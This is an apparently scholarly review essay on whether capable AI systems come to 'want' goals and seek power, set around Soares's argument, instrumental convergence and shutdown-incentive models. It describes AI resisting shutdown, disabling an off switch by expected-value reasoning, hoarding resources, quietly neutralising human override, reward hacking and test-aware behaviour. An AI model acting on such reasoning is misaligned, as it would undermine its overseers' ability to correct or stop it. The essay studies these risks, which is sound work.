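Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, set out this defence in 2023. People were asking when the researchers who had expected AI systems to become agents would change their minds, since language models could do a great deal and didn't seem to want anything. Soares replied that language models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, or a series of books with plenty of foreshadowing. He thought that these were more or less the same fact, for the following reasons:

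1. Long tasks in the real world meet surprises that nobody can plan for in advance.
2. A system that wanders off towards something else whenever it meets a surprise won't finish. To succeed reliably, it has to keep re-aiming at the same target.
3. Re-aiming at the same target despite obstacles is what "wanting" means here.
4. So systems that get better at long tasks will show more wanting.

Soares illustrates the third step with an example he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder. Nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples. But if a blender spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start talking about its goals, even if we had no idea what was going on inside it.

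Since the third step is a definition, the argument depends on the first two. Soares had defended the first by asking what a complete plan would look like. Suppose a biologist will run 20 experiments in a row, each with 10 possible results. A plan that covered every case would have 10²⁰ branches, and many of these would require the planner to make sense of a surprising result that will never occur. It takes much less work to reason about the actual results as they arrive. Even in chess, nobody can write down at the start of a game what to play against every possible reply.

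Soares uses humans as evidence for the second step. People who want a good meal keep finding ways to get one, even after hunting their usual prey to extinction, and he thinks it is no accident that evolution produced such creatures. He calls the link between long tasks and wanting almost a tautology, and says that success at them without more wanting would be a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise.

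One reader replied that if the claim is trivial then its consequences are trivial too, and tried to work out what success really requires. If a system achieves an outcome with probability p, then

P(an obstacle it cannot overcome occurs) ≤ 1 − p

If roads are often closed, a delivery robot that completes 99 per cent of its rounds can't be giving up at the first closed road. But if somebody tries to switch it off on one round in ten thousand, it could give in every time and still complete 99 per cent of its rounds. So reliability requires a system to overcome common obstacles, but whether it would also overcome a rare one depends on how its skills generalize, which is an empirical question that the definition of wanting doesn't settle.

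### A target nobody chose

Soares also claimed that the target need not be the one that training rewarded or the user requested, though he admitted that he gave even less argument for this. He again used evolution as his example. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and these wants led them to leave many descendants. Aliens watching them might have concluded that humans were trying to spread their genes. Then humans invented birth control, which showed that they had been pursuing other things. Similarly, training may produce a system that pursues a mix of things that correlated with success in training.

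A sceptical reader doubted that attentive aliens would have been fooled, since an Egyptian papyrus from about 1850 BC already contains recipes for contraceptives. If the comparison with AI holds, this is mildly encouraging, because close observation might reveal that a system has the wrong target well before the system is powerful enough for the difference to be disastrous. But the aliens would have needed to watch what humans did when they could have sex without reproducing, and not just count descendants.

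Soares then concludes that a system that has learned to surmount obstacles in general, and is pursuing a target nobody chose, will treat people who try to shut it down as one more obstacle. This step takes the argument from "wants" to "resists". It follows only if the system keeps a target that nobody asked for and can recognize shutdown and work around it. A system that always switched to its user's latest request would meet the definition of wanting but not the first condition.

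Yudkowsky and Soares kept the behavioural definition in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Learning to Want*, the online resource page for its third chapter, describes an AI that "wants" something as one that anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change. Yudkowsky and Soares say that building AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things will "tend" to produce wanting, which is a more cautious claim than that such an AI without wants would be a contradiction.

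The word "anticipating" makes the definition more demanding than the blender example suggests, because the blender responds to the oranges only once they are inside it. A system has to anticipate shutdown to prevent it on purpose, so the 2025 definition is closer to the kind of wanting the risk argument depends on. But it is also harder to show that a system meets it.

### The overturned chessboard

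Soares counted a chess engine's play as an early and limited case of wanting, because an engine that wins however its opponent moves reliably steers the board towards checkmate, as though checkmate were its goal. Another reader objected that the engine would do nothing to stop him if he overturned the board, swapped the pieces in the middle of a game or refused to make its moves for it, and that it does not represent the game as something happening in the real world. He concluded that Soares must either say that the engine wants to win, in which case we can infer nothing from a system's wants about what it will do in the real world, or say that it doesn't, in which case a system can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

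The solution is to distinguish a want's strength from its scope. A want is strong if the system overcomes difficult obstacles of the kinds it responds to. Its scope is the range of situations in which the system steers towards the outcome, and the kinds of interference it treats as obstacles. A chess engine's want is extremely strong, since the best human players can't stop it from winning, but its scope is a single game. Making the engine better at chess doesn't extend that scope to the table, the opponent's hands or the power supply.

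Defenders of Soares replied that the engine's scope is narrow because its training doesn't reward it for knowing about anything but chess. By contrast, if developers took a system that has learned from much of what humans have written and can output any text, and trained it very hard never to lose at chess, it could find strategies outside the game, the most reliable of which is never to play. Similarly, software that the programmer Tom Murphy wrote to learn to play old video games avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game.

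The critic thought that training a general model to play chess would probably just produce one that was very good at chess, and that it would threaten its opponents only if someone rewarded it for doing so. His opponent conceded that the example was badly specified, but said that training hard for a distant result, without constraining how the system gets it, encourages strategies that nobody had in mind. Both may be right. Murphy's software used the pause button because pausing was an available action and led to a better score. A general model has many more actions available, so its wants can have a wider scope, but we would still have to find out which actions its training led it to take.

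A want's scope also includes how long it lasts, which may be one move, an afternoon's work or a lifetime. One participant in the 2023 discussion observed that many human wants come and go without people trying to preserve them, much as a business that makes apple pies opens when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't. Someone answered that pies are only a means, and that the baker's desires for money and status persist. That is often true, but people also come to care about things for their own sake, such as getting outdoors every day, and then gradually stop caring when the habit no longer does them any good. If AI systems have wants like these, the wants could guide much skilful behaviour without making the systems tend to protect those wants from change.

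### Wants that change with the prompt

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, agreed with Soares that more powerful systems are more likely to want things, but thought Soares was overstating the connection with long tasks. A model that is good at answering the question "Which action would lead to the most X?" need not want X in any sense that matters to the risk argument. Asking the same model about Y can help show whether it does. For example, a model might give excellent advice on filling a concert hall, and suggest a replacement when the singer falls ill. If it wants the hall to be full, its advice on keeping the hall empty for repairs should be poor, or should somehow lead to a full hall. If that advice is just as good, the model probably wants neither outcome and is just skilled at predicting the results of actions.

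If a new question can replace what an AI system wants, its wants are easy to control, and Christiano pointed out that the risk argument relies on people being unable to control or test them. He accused Soares of equivocating between the claim that a system that completes a long task wanted, by definition, to complete it and the claim that a system that wants something will undermine tests and safety measures. If he is right, this is an inflationary slide even though both claims define wanting by behaviour, because the first is about pursuing the goal in the prompt, while the second requires a goal that conflicts with what the people in charge are trying to do.

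Soares's argument about the biologist suggests the reply that asking a model once for a complete plan won't work, because a hard enough task requires the model's help at every stage. Critics answered that one can ask it again at every stage. A program could feed in the latest results each hour, ask for the best next action and carry it out. The whole system would then steer persistently towards the target, but the model might only be giving good answers.

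So we have to specify which system we are talking about. A calculator has no preferences about the world, even when it is part of a machine that steers a rocket. Similarly, the combination of a model, a prompt and a loop can have behavioural wants that the model doesn't have by itself. The combination may be just as good as a model with its own wants at getting round obstacles, including people who stand in its way. But someone who can edit the prompt can change a target written there, whereas editing the prompt may not remove a target that training has put into the network.

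How developers train the model may determine which of these they get. One critic imagines an AI system that works on a project for six months. Its developers could reward it at the end according to the outcome, or a person could review each hour of its work and rate how promising the actions look. The second scheme seems more likely to produce a system that wants to impress the reviewer than one that wants the six-month outcome. The system might perform worse, because the reviewer will miss some good ideas and approve some bad ones. But waiting for the outcome is very expensive, even for tasks that take two hours, so developers have a practical reason to reward shorter steps.

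Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, defended Soares. He said that something can count as a want even if people can see and control it. He suggested first establishing that ability at long tasks goes together with wanting, and then arguing about whether the wants of future systems will be transparent and controllable. He agreed that the risk argument depends heavily on the second question. He thought people would be in pretty good shape if they could keep reading a system's real reasoning until AI was more capable than humans.

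Christiano replied that if prompted models count as wanting things, language models in 2023 already wanted many things, and it was hard to see what Soares meant by saying that they didn't. The people Soares was answering knew that a model could pursue a goal someone gave it. Their point was that models didn't seem to have preferences about their own training, or preferences that stayed the same over time. Kokotajlo answered that wanting is a matter of degree, and that prompting a model and running it in a loop moves it further along the scale, though still not as far as a human.

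The disagreement was smaller than it seemed. One critic said it would be clearer to tell people that language model agents already want things, that they are becoming more competent, and that it would be increasingly scary if they wanted something at cross-purposes to humans. Kokotajlo said he was already telling people almost exactly that. The word "if" in this version marks the bridging premise that the definition had hidden, which is that some of these systems will want things that people neither chose nor can easily change.

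In Christiano's account of how that could happen, a system that gets high reward in many different contexts is likely to want reward in the behavioural sense, or to want something that reliably accompanies it. He expected this tendency to grow with general competence, but not especially with task length. Some critics found the agents of 2023 reassuring because people wrote the prompts and loops by hand and could read a model's intermediate goals in its written reasoning. They conceded that this reassurance would weaken if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning to train language models, so the 2023 reassurance is not reliable today.

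### Objections to the word

Lance Fortnow's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book and rejects their vocabulary altogether. Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, thinks of computing in terms of a Turing machine, an idealized device that reads and writes memory by following simple instructions. He says such a device has no wants or desires. A program may be impossible to understand, since Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can determine from any program's code whether its output has a given property. But Fortnow warns against treating our failure to understand a program as evidence that it desires anything. If an AI system seems to pursue goals, he thinks this is a property of its training, not evidence of independent agency.

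Some of his readers replied that human brains presumably compute too, so computation must be able to produce at least a convincing appearance of desires and goals. They also thought a system could follow instructions at one level and be an agent at a higher level. These seem good answers to the argument from Turing machines. The crawling blender would no doubt be following instructions, but its owner would still be wise to predict that it would head for the pantry. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that goal-oriented behaviour is a property of training, since they expect training to produce it.

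Fortnow's better argument is that the book introduces wants as a way of reasoning about AI, and that later chapters treat a superintelligent system as having preferences and acting in its own self-interest. Someone who defines wanting by behaviour can say that a system steers towards an outcome, but needs a further argument to say that the system has interests of its own, or that its survival is among the outcomes it steers towards. Calling the behaviour "wanting" makes the need for that argument easy to overlook, because the creatures we usually describe as wanting things also want to stay alive.

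Other writers have adopted the behavioural sense openly. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that the law will have to govern AI systems directly, because the systems make their own decisions in pursuit of their own goals. They call the reasoning "purely pragmatic" and say it doesn't depend on AI being conscious or sentient. If a penalty would set back a system's goal by more than a harmful act would advance it, a competent system will refrain from the act, whether or not it feels anything.

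A penalty deters an AI system only if the system will still be pursuing its goal when the penalty arrives. Arbel and colleagues imagine a person in 2030 who accepts an assistant's offer to improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems, and the connection improves. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive to say that the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the systems involved no longer exist, and nobody can say how many separate AI actors there were. The user approved only a faster connection, but a want that comes from a prompt and lasts for twenty minutes can cause serious harm if its scope includes other people's networks.

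The paper proposes a kind of company that humans own and AI systems run, so that the law has something stable to deal with. The systems in charge would have reasons to share control only with others that have the same goals. Companies that did this badly would waste their money and computing power and go out of business, and those that pursue a coherent set of goals would remain. So Arbel and colleagues attribute goals to present-day systems, but rely on incentives and selection to produce the lasting, coherent goals that their proposal needs. If they are right about how selection would work, their companies would also supply some of the persistence that the risk argument needs.

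By contrast, Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, write that the goals of AI agents are for now "mostly specified exogenously", meaning that people supply them. A passenger tells a self-driving car where to go, and an engineer tells a coding agent what to build. The system is free only to choose sub-goals and carry out plans. Arbel and colleagues agree that people set the tasks, but point out that a system pursues a task as it understands it, and that training, prompts and stored memories all affect what it ends up pursuing. Whether to call that the system's own goal is partly a question of definition, but whether the same goal would appear under a different prompt is a question of fact.

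Chai and Railton see agency as a cluster of seven capacities that work together:

- representing the environment and the available behaviours
- having or acquiring goals
- assigning expected values to behaviours
- selecting and starting behaviours
- planning and monitoring progress
- learning from the difference between what the system expected and what happened
- doing all of this more or less independently

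A sponge larva has some of these to a small degree, since it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner also has some of them if it learns a map of the room and checks how dusty the room is.

Chai and Railton think agency is linked to intelligence because an agent that acts on an expectation finds out whether it was right. AlphaZero became better at chess and Go as its developers removed human input and let it learn from playing against itself. This argument gives some independent support to Soares's expectation that capable systems will be agents, because it is based on how learning works and not on the definition of a word. It doesn't show that such systems will choose their own final goals. AlphaZero became very independent in how it won at chess, but winning remained its goal. Chai and Railton do note that animals and people revise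 their final goals, and that behaviour is more flexible when less of it is built in.

### What longer tasks have brought

In 2023 another critic of Soares predicted that AI systems would be able to do long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without having general goals that carried across situations. He gave a 70 per cent chance that by December 2025 an AI system could write novels that blinded judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookstore. If one could, he was 85 per cent confident that a system as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. He admitted that he didn't know how to define "tool-like" in a way that Soares would accept.

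Someone replied that defining wanting was almost the whole disagreement, and might first require a lot of scientific progress. The critic thought that a panel of researchers could simply rate how much a system seemed to want things. He also asked what evidence Soares had used to judge that language models didn't want much. The question was fair, because if nobody can say what wanting looks like, nobody can claim that its absence in 2023 confirmed the theory.

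The best-known evidence about long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt them. A model's *50 per cent time horizon* is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

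The exact values are uncertain. In March 2026, METR published a correction that lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are not long enough. A horizon of 16 hours also doesn't mean that a model can be trusted with two days of someone's work, since it fails half the time on tasks of that length. But these corrections are small compared with an increase from minutes to many hours.

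A model that completes a programming task of several hours has to recover from failed commands and mistaken guesses, and then return to what it was doing. So ability at long tasks and behavioural wanting have increased together, as Soares expected. His definition ties them so closely that they could hardly have done otherwise. The horizons measure the strength of a want and, to some extent, how long it can last. They give very little evidence about whether it extends beyond the task, because METR supplies a goal, the model pursues it, and the attempt ends. Arbel and colleagues cite METR's finding that AI could complete tasks of nearly five hours when they argue that AI systems have independent goals. The finding supports their claim that systems make many decisions no human reviews, but a model could do equally well on these tasks if all its goals came from the prompt.

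Researchers have also tried to measure goal-directedness separately from ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, an interim research report, gives three reasons to do so. An AI system that only pretended to share its developers' goals would have to be good at following its own. Developers also need to know how robustly a model sticks to the goals they prescribe, and a goal-directed model could be more dangerous in the wrong hands than a mere tool. Only the first reason concerns goals a model might already have. A test in which the researcher prescribes the goal measures a skill that such a system would need, but it doesn't show that the system has a goal of its own.

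Tom Everitt and colleagues take a similar approach in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They ask how far a model uses its abilities towards a goal someone gives it. They test the model on the parts of a task separately to find out what it can do, then compare this with how well it does on the whole task. For example, suppose a model measures objects accurately when that is its only task, but guesses carelessly when measuring is one step in a longer job. Its poor result on the longer job is then due to a lack of application rather than skill.

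They found that most of the models they tested were not fully goal-directed in this sense. Each model's scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts urging the models to try harder made only a moderate difference. So how hard a model tries seems to be partly a stable trait of the model, but this trait isn't a goal. A conscientious employee may put the same effort into every project without caring what the company makes.

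The same distinction applies to other stable tendencies. One of Fortnow's readers wondered whether flattery by language models was a reason to take the intentional stance towards them. A flattering model may agree with nearly everyone on any subject, so training can clearly give models habits that users didn't request. But a model that wanted approval would have to keep pursuing it when flattery stopped working. If flattery began to annoy a particular user, for instance, such a model would switch to honest criticism, while a model with only the habit would keep flattering.

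The time horizons and the goal-directedness scores therefore show that models pursue goals from their prompts much more effectively than they did in 2023. They don't show whether models that can do longer tasks have also gained goals that persist from one prompt to the next, because the researchers chose the goal in both cases. To look for persistent goals, one could extend Christiano's question about Y. A researcher might ask a model to plan a journey, balance a budget and repair a program, and arrange each task so that the model could bring about the same further outcome by doing the task slightly worse. If the model kept bringing about that outcome by different means, even when the instructions discouraged it, the prompt would no longer explain its behaviour well. A model that recognized the test might behave differently during it, so a negative result would be less informative. The shutdown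 experiments apply this idea to one outcome, the model staying switched on.

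## From having a goal to seeking power

Suppose a system has a goal that lasts from one task to the next. To conclude that the system is dangerous, people who make the risk argument also need a reason to think it will seek power whatever its goal is, and they usually cite instrumental convergence.

Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives". The paper opens with the example of a chess-playing robot, in a passage that Clark (2026) quotes at length in *The Veto Variable*. Omohundro claimed that without special precautions the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He argued that it would do these things without being programmed to, because they come from "the intrinsic nature of goal driven systems". He called these behaviors drives, meaning "tendencies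 which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

Ordinary chess engines don't behave like this, because their goals are limited to a single game. "Goal driven" describes both them and Omohundro's robot, so the term doesn't capture this difference.

Nick Bostrom stated the thesis more carefully in 2012. He wrote that some things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its goal for a wide range of final goals and situations, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued" by many intelligent agents. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming smarter, better technology and more resources. He combined this with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. So even if we can't guess a superintelligent system's final goal, we can supposedly predict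 some of what it will do. A system whose only final goal was to calculate the decimals of pi would often have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats to itself. It might cooperate with people for years, then turn against them once it predicted that doing so would produce more decimals.

Bostrom's sentence starts with what would be useful to an agent and, after the word "implying", moves to what agents will do. He was more cautious about survival, writing that agents would care about it "to some degree" under "a fairly wide range of conditions".

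Philosophers have long looked for things that everyone has reason to do, and their conclusions have usually been more optimistic than Bostrom's. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* mentions Kant's argument that people with limited powers will sometimes need help, whatever their goals, and so have reason to want a world in which people help each other. This argument doesn't reassure Bostrom, because he is thinking of agents that may not need anyone's help.

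### Robbing a bank

Thorstad divides the thesis into separate claims. The table adds the sense of "agent" that each one needs.

| Claim | Content | Sense of "agent" needed | What would lead to the next claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Certain things would help to achieve a wide range of goals. | An optimizer is enough, since it has a score that these things could raise. | The agent can recognize and obtain these things, and they are worth the cost to it. |
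| Goal Pursuit | Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things. | Behavioural wanting, with a scope that includes these things | The agent wants them so much that nothing else it cares about holds it back. |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. | Behavioural wanting that is strong, wide in scope and largely unopposed by other wants | |

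Goal Realization is true of a chess engine because more memory would help it win, but Goal Pursuit is false of it because the engine never tries to get more memory. None of the claims requires thick agency.

Thorstad illustrates the gaps with his own attitude to money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes his employer will keep paying him every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that very few people seek permanent control over humanity, partly because most of us find the idea unappealing.

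Thorstad might well rob the bank if he lacked his other values, and he might also rob it if he kept them but wanted something else badly enough to outweigh them. So we can't predict the robbery just from the fact that money is useful. We also need to know what else he cares about and how much.

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives a more mundane reason not to pursue something useful. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Some people have told him that acquiring wealth and technology would have much lower costs for a superintelligence. He replies that a cost is something one doesn't want, so claims about an agent's costs are already claims about its desires. His reply seems only partly right. A more capable agent would presumably need less time and fail less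 often, whatever it wanted, but its desires would still determine whether wealth or technology was worth the remaining time and risk of failure.

Defenders of the risk argument often try to close these gaps by arguing that advanced AI systems will be misaligned. Thorstad thinks some misalignment is likely, but that it would have to be severe to be dangerous. A system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. A dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or so much weight to something else that achieving it would outweigh that harm.

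Many systems have learned the wrong thing. For example, an agent rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Thorstad replies that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was that it wouldn't, and that its aim would be to save lives and end suffering. This shows that the model could recognize the competing considerations, but not that they would guide what a system did over months of research, as Thorstad's reply requires.

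### Goals picked at random

Gallow tests the thesis with decision theory. He grants that a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia, will have desires, although he thinks it is fair to ask why it would. He also grants that we should treat these desires as a random sample of all possible desires, even though training a system for a task might make it more likely to want to do that task. Then he asks what we could predict about Sia's choices.

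Some desires clearly make it irrational to seek power. If Sia only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would keep them waiting. More generally, suppose Sia values each possible outcome independently of the others and is as likely to value it above the average as below. Then, for any two options with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one of them is "acquire resources".

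Biases appear when there are more options. Suppose Sia can pull one of three levers. One lever has a certain outcome, and each of the others has two possible outcomes, decided by a coin toss. All five outcomes are different, and their values come independently from the same bell curve. Sia will pull the lever with the certain outcome about 37 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if there were no bias, because the average of two random values tends to be less extreme than a single random value. The certain outcome is therefore more often the best of the three (and also more often the worst). Gallow concludes that there is a bias towards choices that leave less to chance.

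Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome, and another leads to a room where Sia can choose among three. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, so Sia will take the second door three times in four. If the single outcome is being switched off, Sia will usually stay on. But Gallow denies that this is a general bias towards survival or power. A system might survive longest by sealing itself in a vault, where it would have almost nothing to choose between.

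Finally, Gallow finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that instrumental rationality requires this. He finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list. The biases he finds only make a choice more likely than it would be if Sia picked at random, so he thinks they support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

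One critic objected that comparing options two at a time misses what people mean by instrumental convergence. Suppose Sia has ten complete plans available, and nine begin with inventing a better tool. She is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, but there is a nine in ten chance that the plan she most prefers begins with inventing the tool. The objection is correct, and the bias Gallow finds towards having more choices has a similar basis. Whether the same reasoning applies to survival, technology or resources depends on whether most of the plans available in real situations involve them.

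Gallow replied to critics in the discussion of *Instrumental Convergence?* that he was using the standard account of rationality, and that any objection should be to how he assigned probabilities to desires. He said he had chosen the most natural way he could think of, and asked what they would use instead.

A good objection to Gallow's result is that if the value of each outcome is independent, a world with a thousand paperclips may be wonderful for Sia while a world with a thousand and one is dreadful. Most such desires look more like the utility function made up to fit the twitching robot than like anything we would call a goal. Ordinary goals have more structure, and extra resources help much more regularly with goals such as calculating more decimals or making more paperclips. Gallow's result therefore shows how little follows from merely having desires, but a defender of the power-seeking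 argument can still argue that the goals AI systems actually acquire will be ones that resources help achieve.

### When an agent would choose power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats the argument more favourably. He assumes that an agent maximizes expected utility, though he admits that this is a substantive assumption and doubts that coherence arguments establish it. He assumes almost nothing about what the agent values, except that it isn't indifferent to everything. An agent has more power, in his sense, if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

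Suppose one position gives an agent all the options of another and some extra ones. The agent can't do worse in the first position by its own standards and may do better, so an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the first position would let the agent do better whatever it valued, the agent will choose it with probability 1, and will even run a small risk of a bad outcome to get there.

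Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that stays alive can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had died. Free information fits too, since an agent can ignore it. All-purpose resources such as money or energy fit under more idealized assumptions.

Gallow warned against making the thesis true by definition. He argued that the ability to pursue one's ends is always useful if it requires no sacrifice, but so are birthday candles, and we don't expect superintelligent robots to carry them. Tarsney answers that his results aren't true just by definition, since they show that some agents would give something up or take risks to gain power. But he agrees that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs, so one position rarely offers everything another does.

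When there are trade-offs, the more powerful position may depend on what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can exclude any one of them, which leaves the other three equally likely. In the other position, it can boost any one of them to a probability of one half, which leaves the rest at one sixth each. If good outcomes are worth 1 and bad ones 0, the best the agent can expect is:

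| Agent | Exclude one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three good outcomes and one bad | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one good outcome and three bad | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy agent would rather be able to exclude an outcome, while the hard agent would rather be able to boost one. Tarsney generalizes this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

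He thinks an agent's behavior is easier to predict when it has a good chance of getting nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such a chance would tempt most expected utility maximizers, unless they already expected to do very well without that power or would have to give up a lot to get it. If AI systems instead live among many others of comparable strength, as people do, seeking power will often be risky and will rule out things they may value, such as a quiet life. So convergence predicts most about agents that are already close to being able to take over, and less about systems that would first have to reach that position.

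An agent can seek power in Tarsney's sense without taking it from anyone else. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, distinguish being ready for surprises, which they call *goal robust power*, from controlling resources that matter to humanity. An agent with a distant goal will usually seek goal robust power, like a traveller who carries enough money for a taxi in case the bus to the airport breaks down. What makes a plan robust depends on the goal. A chess player tries to control the centre of the board, while someone who wants to be a Catholic monk has little use for money. Levinstein and Rushing therefore expect an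 AI system with goals to prepare for surprises and protect its own survival, but are unsure whether it would try to control resources that people need. They put the probability that an advanced system would seek power in a way that threatened humanity's existence at 25 per cent.

### Compared with doing what?

Sharadin grants that an agent has a reason to do whatever promotes its goals, but he questions whether acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal.

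On the most familiar account, an action promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more probable, but this doesn't specify what to compare the action with. The comparison can't always be with doing nothing. Sharadin imagines a job applicant, Artie, who will get the job only if he does nothing more about it. Doing nothing is then the only thing that promotes his goal, but it can't make success more probable than doing nothing does. Sharadin's solution is to say that doing one thing *rather than* another promotes a goal.

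The claim about resources is therefore incomplete until we say what acquiring them is being compared with. If Sia wants to deliver milk, buying up dairy farms may be better than standing still, but it is worse than walking to the shop. Sharadin concludes that neither this account of promotion nor its main rival supports the dangerous version of convergence. He also suspects that if there are convergent reasons to hoard resources, they are usually very weak.

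His argument doesn't rule out danger from an agent that wants as many decimals of pi as possible, since hoarding resources may serve that goal better than anything else it could do. But it means defenders have to compare seizing resources with the best available alternative, not just with doing nothing.

### Goals that take time

Clark argues that at least one part of the thesis doesn't depend on random goals at all. If a goal takes time to achieve, then shutting the agent down too early makes it less likely to succeed, whatever the goal is. In a simple case, an agent that finishes will achieve something worth X, and achieves nothing if people stop it first. If the probability that they stop it is q, its expected achievement is

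(1 − q) × X

An agent that can reduce this probability to q′, at a cost of c, gains by doing so only if

(q − q′) × X > c

Suppose the finished job is worth 100 points to the agent and there is a 2 per cent chance that someone will stop it. Disabling the off switch would gain the agent 2 points on average. If the time this took and the risk of discovery would lose it 5 points, the agent does better to leave the switch alone. If the chance of being stopped were 20 per cent, it would do better to disable the switch, because the average gain would be 20 points.

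The claim that shutdown would be a loss is only a case of Goal Realization. Unplugging a kettle also stops it from boiling water, and nobody expects the kettle to resist. Clark therefore requires more than a goal that takes time to achieve. His agent must also be able to reason about its own goal and the people who might override it, have preferences that satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and treat its goal as settled, so that it doesn't regard being overridden as a useful correction. An agent unsure what its goal should be might prefer to let people intervene. Even then, Clark concedes that he has shown "an incentive, not a prediction", because he hasn't shown how large the incentive is.

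His argument does cast doubt on the common reassurance that an AI system that truly valued human welfare would be safe. Such a system would have no reason to kill everyone, but it could still gain by making sure that nobody ever used their power to stop it. It might do this without harming anybody, by persuading people or making itself indispensable, so that they kept the formal right to override it but never used it.

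The size of the incentive depends partly on how people treat AI systems, as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out in replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI. One critic observed that states seek power without destroying all their rivals. The three agree that the general point has some force, but answer that peace between states relies on deterrence, which may not work against a far more powerful AI. They add that AI systems may operate in hostile conditions, where people constantly replace them with better models, take the products of their labour and frustrate their goals. In Clark's terms, such conditions would raise q and so make resistance more worthwhile.

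Cappelen and colleagues suggest estimating three probabilities: that an AI system will seek power and self-preservation, that people will treat it very badly, and that catastrophe will follow if both happen. Multiplying made-up values of 50, 40 and 20 per cent gives 4 per cent. They accept a small number because they treat convergence as only one of several reasons to doubt that alignment will succeed. At least one of them believes that present-day language models literally have beliefs, desires and intentions. The estimate doesn't depend on that view, though it does require a system whose goals last long enough for bad treatment to frustrate them.

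### Agents with many values

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) objects to the idea that an agent optimizes a single quantity. He argues that real values are numerous and affect one another, and that achieving a goal in the real world usually means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits. He says no physically possible computer could work out a complete utility function for that, and concludes that Bostrom's scenario can't arise. He also argues that language models get their goals from users' prompts and lack the drive to maintain themselves that evolution gave living things.

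The point about computation proves less than he claims. People can't calculate complete utility functions either, yet many seek money and power. Omohundro and Bostrom also don't assume an inborn drive to survive, since they think a capable agent would work out that survival was useful.

But if a system only needs to keep things within limits, it may stop acquiring resources once it has enough. Someone who wants a comfortable room needs a heater and perhaps a spare, and has little use for more. A system that has to keep things within limits forever might still accumulate enormous reserves in case of trouble. If the goal comes from a prompt and ends with the task, the system may have little time to use any power it gains. Heylighen is therefore right that the kind of goal matters, but he hasn't shown that AI systems can't have the dangerous kind.

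### Which goals lead to power-seeking

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who argues from incentives has to identify the criterion by which the system chooses, and explain why that criterion is relevant. Four properties of a system's goal, and of what the system knows, seem to matter most:

- **Persistence.** Acquiring power usually pays off later, so the goal has to last until then. A route planner optimizes a journey, returns the answer and has nothing left to achieve.
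- **Reach beyond the task.** The goal must make events outside the assigned task count as helping or hindering. A chess engine optimizes its position on the board, and nothing that happens to the table affects its score.
- **Few competing goals.** Other goals must not outweigh the benefits of power. An optimizer may have a single score that combines many things, as when a delivery program weighs speed against fuel, noise and the risk of hitting a cyclist.
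- **Knowledge of its own situation.** The system must register that people could stop it and that it could do something about this. A phone's route planner will happily plan a five-hour drive when the phone has ten minutes of battery left.

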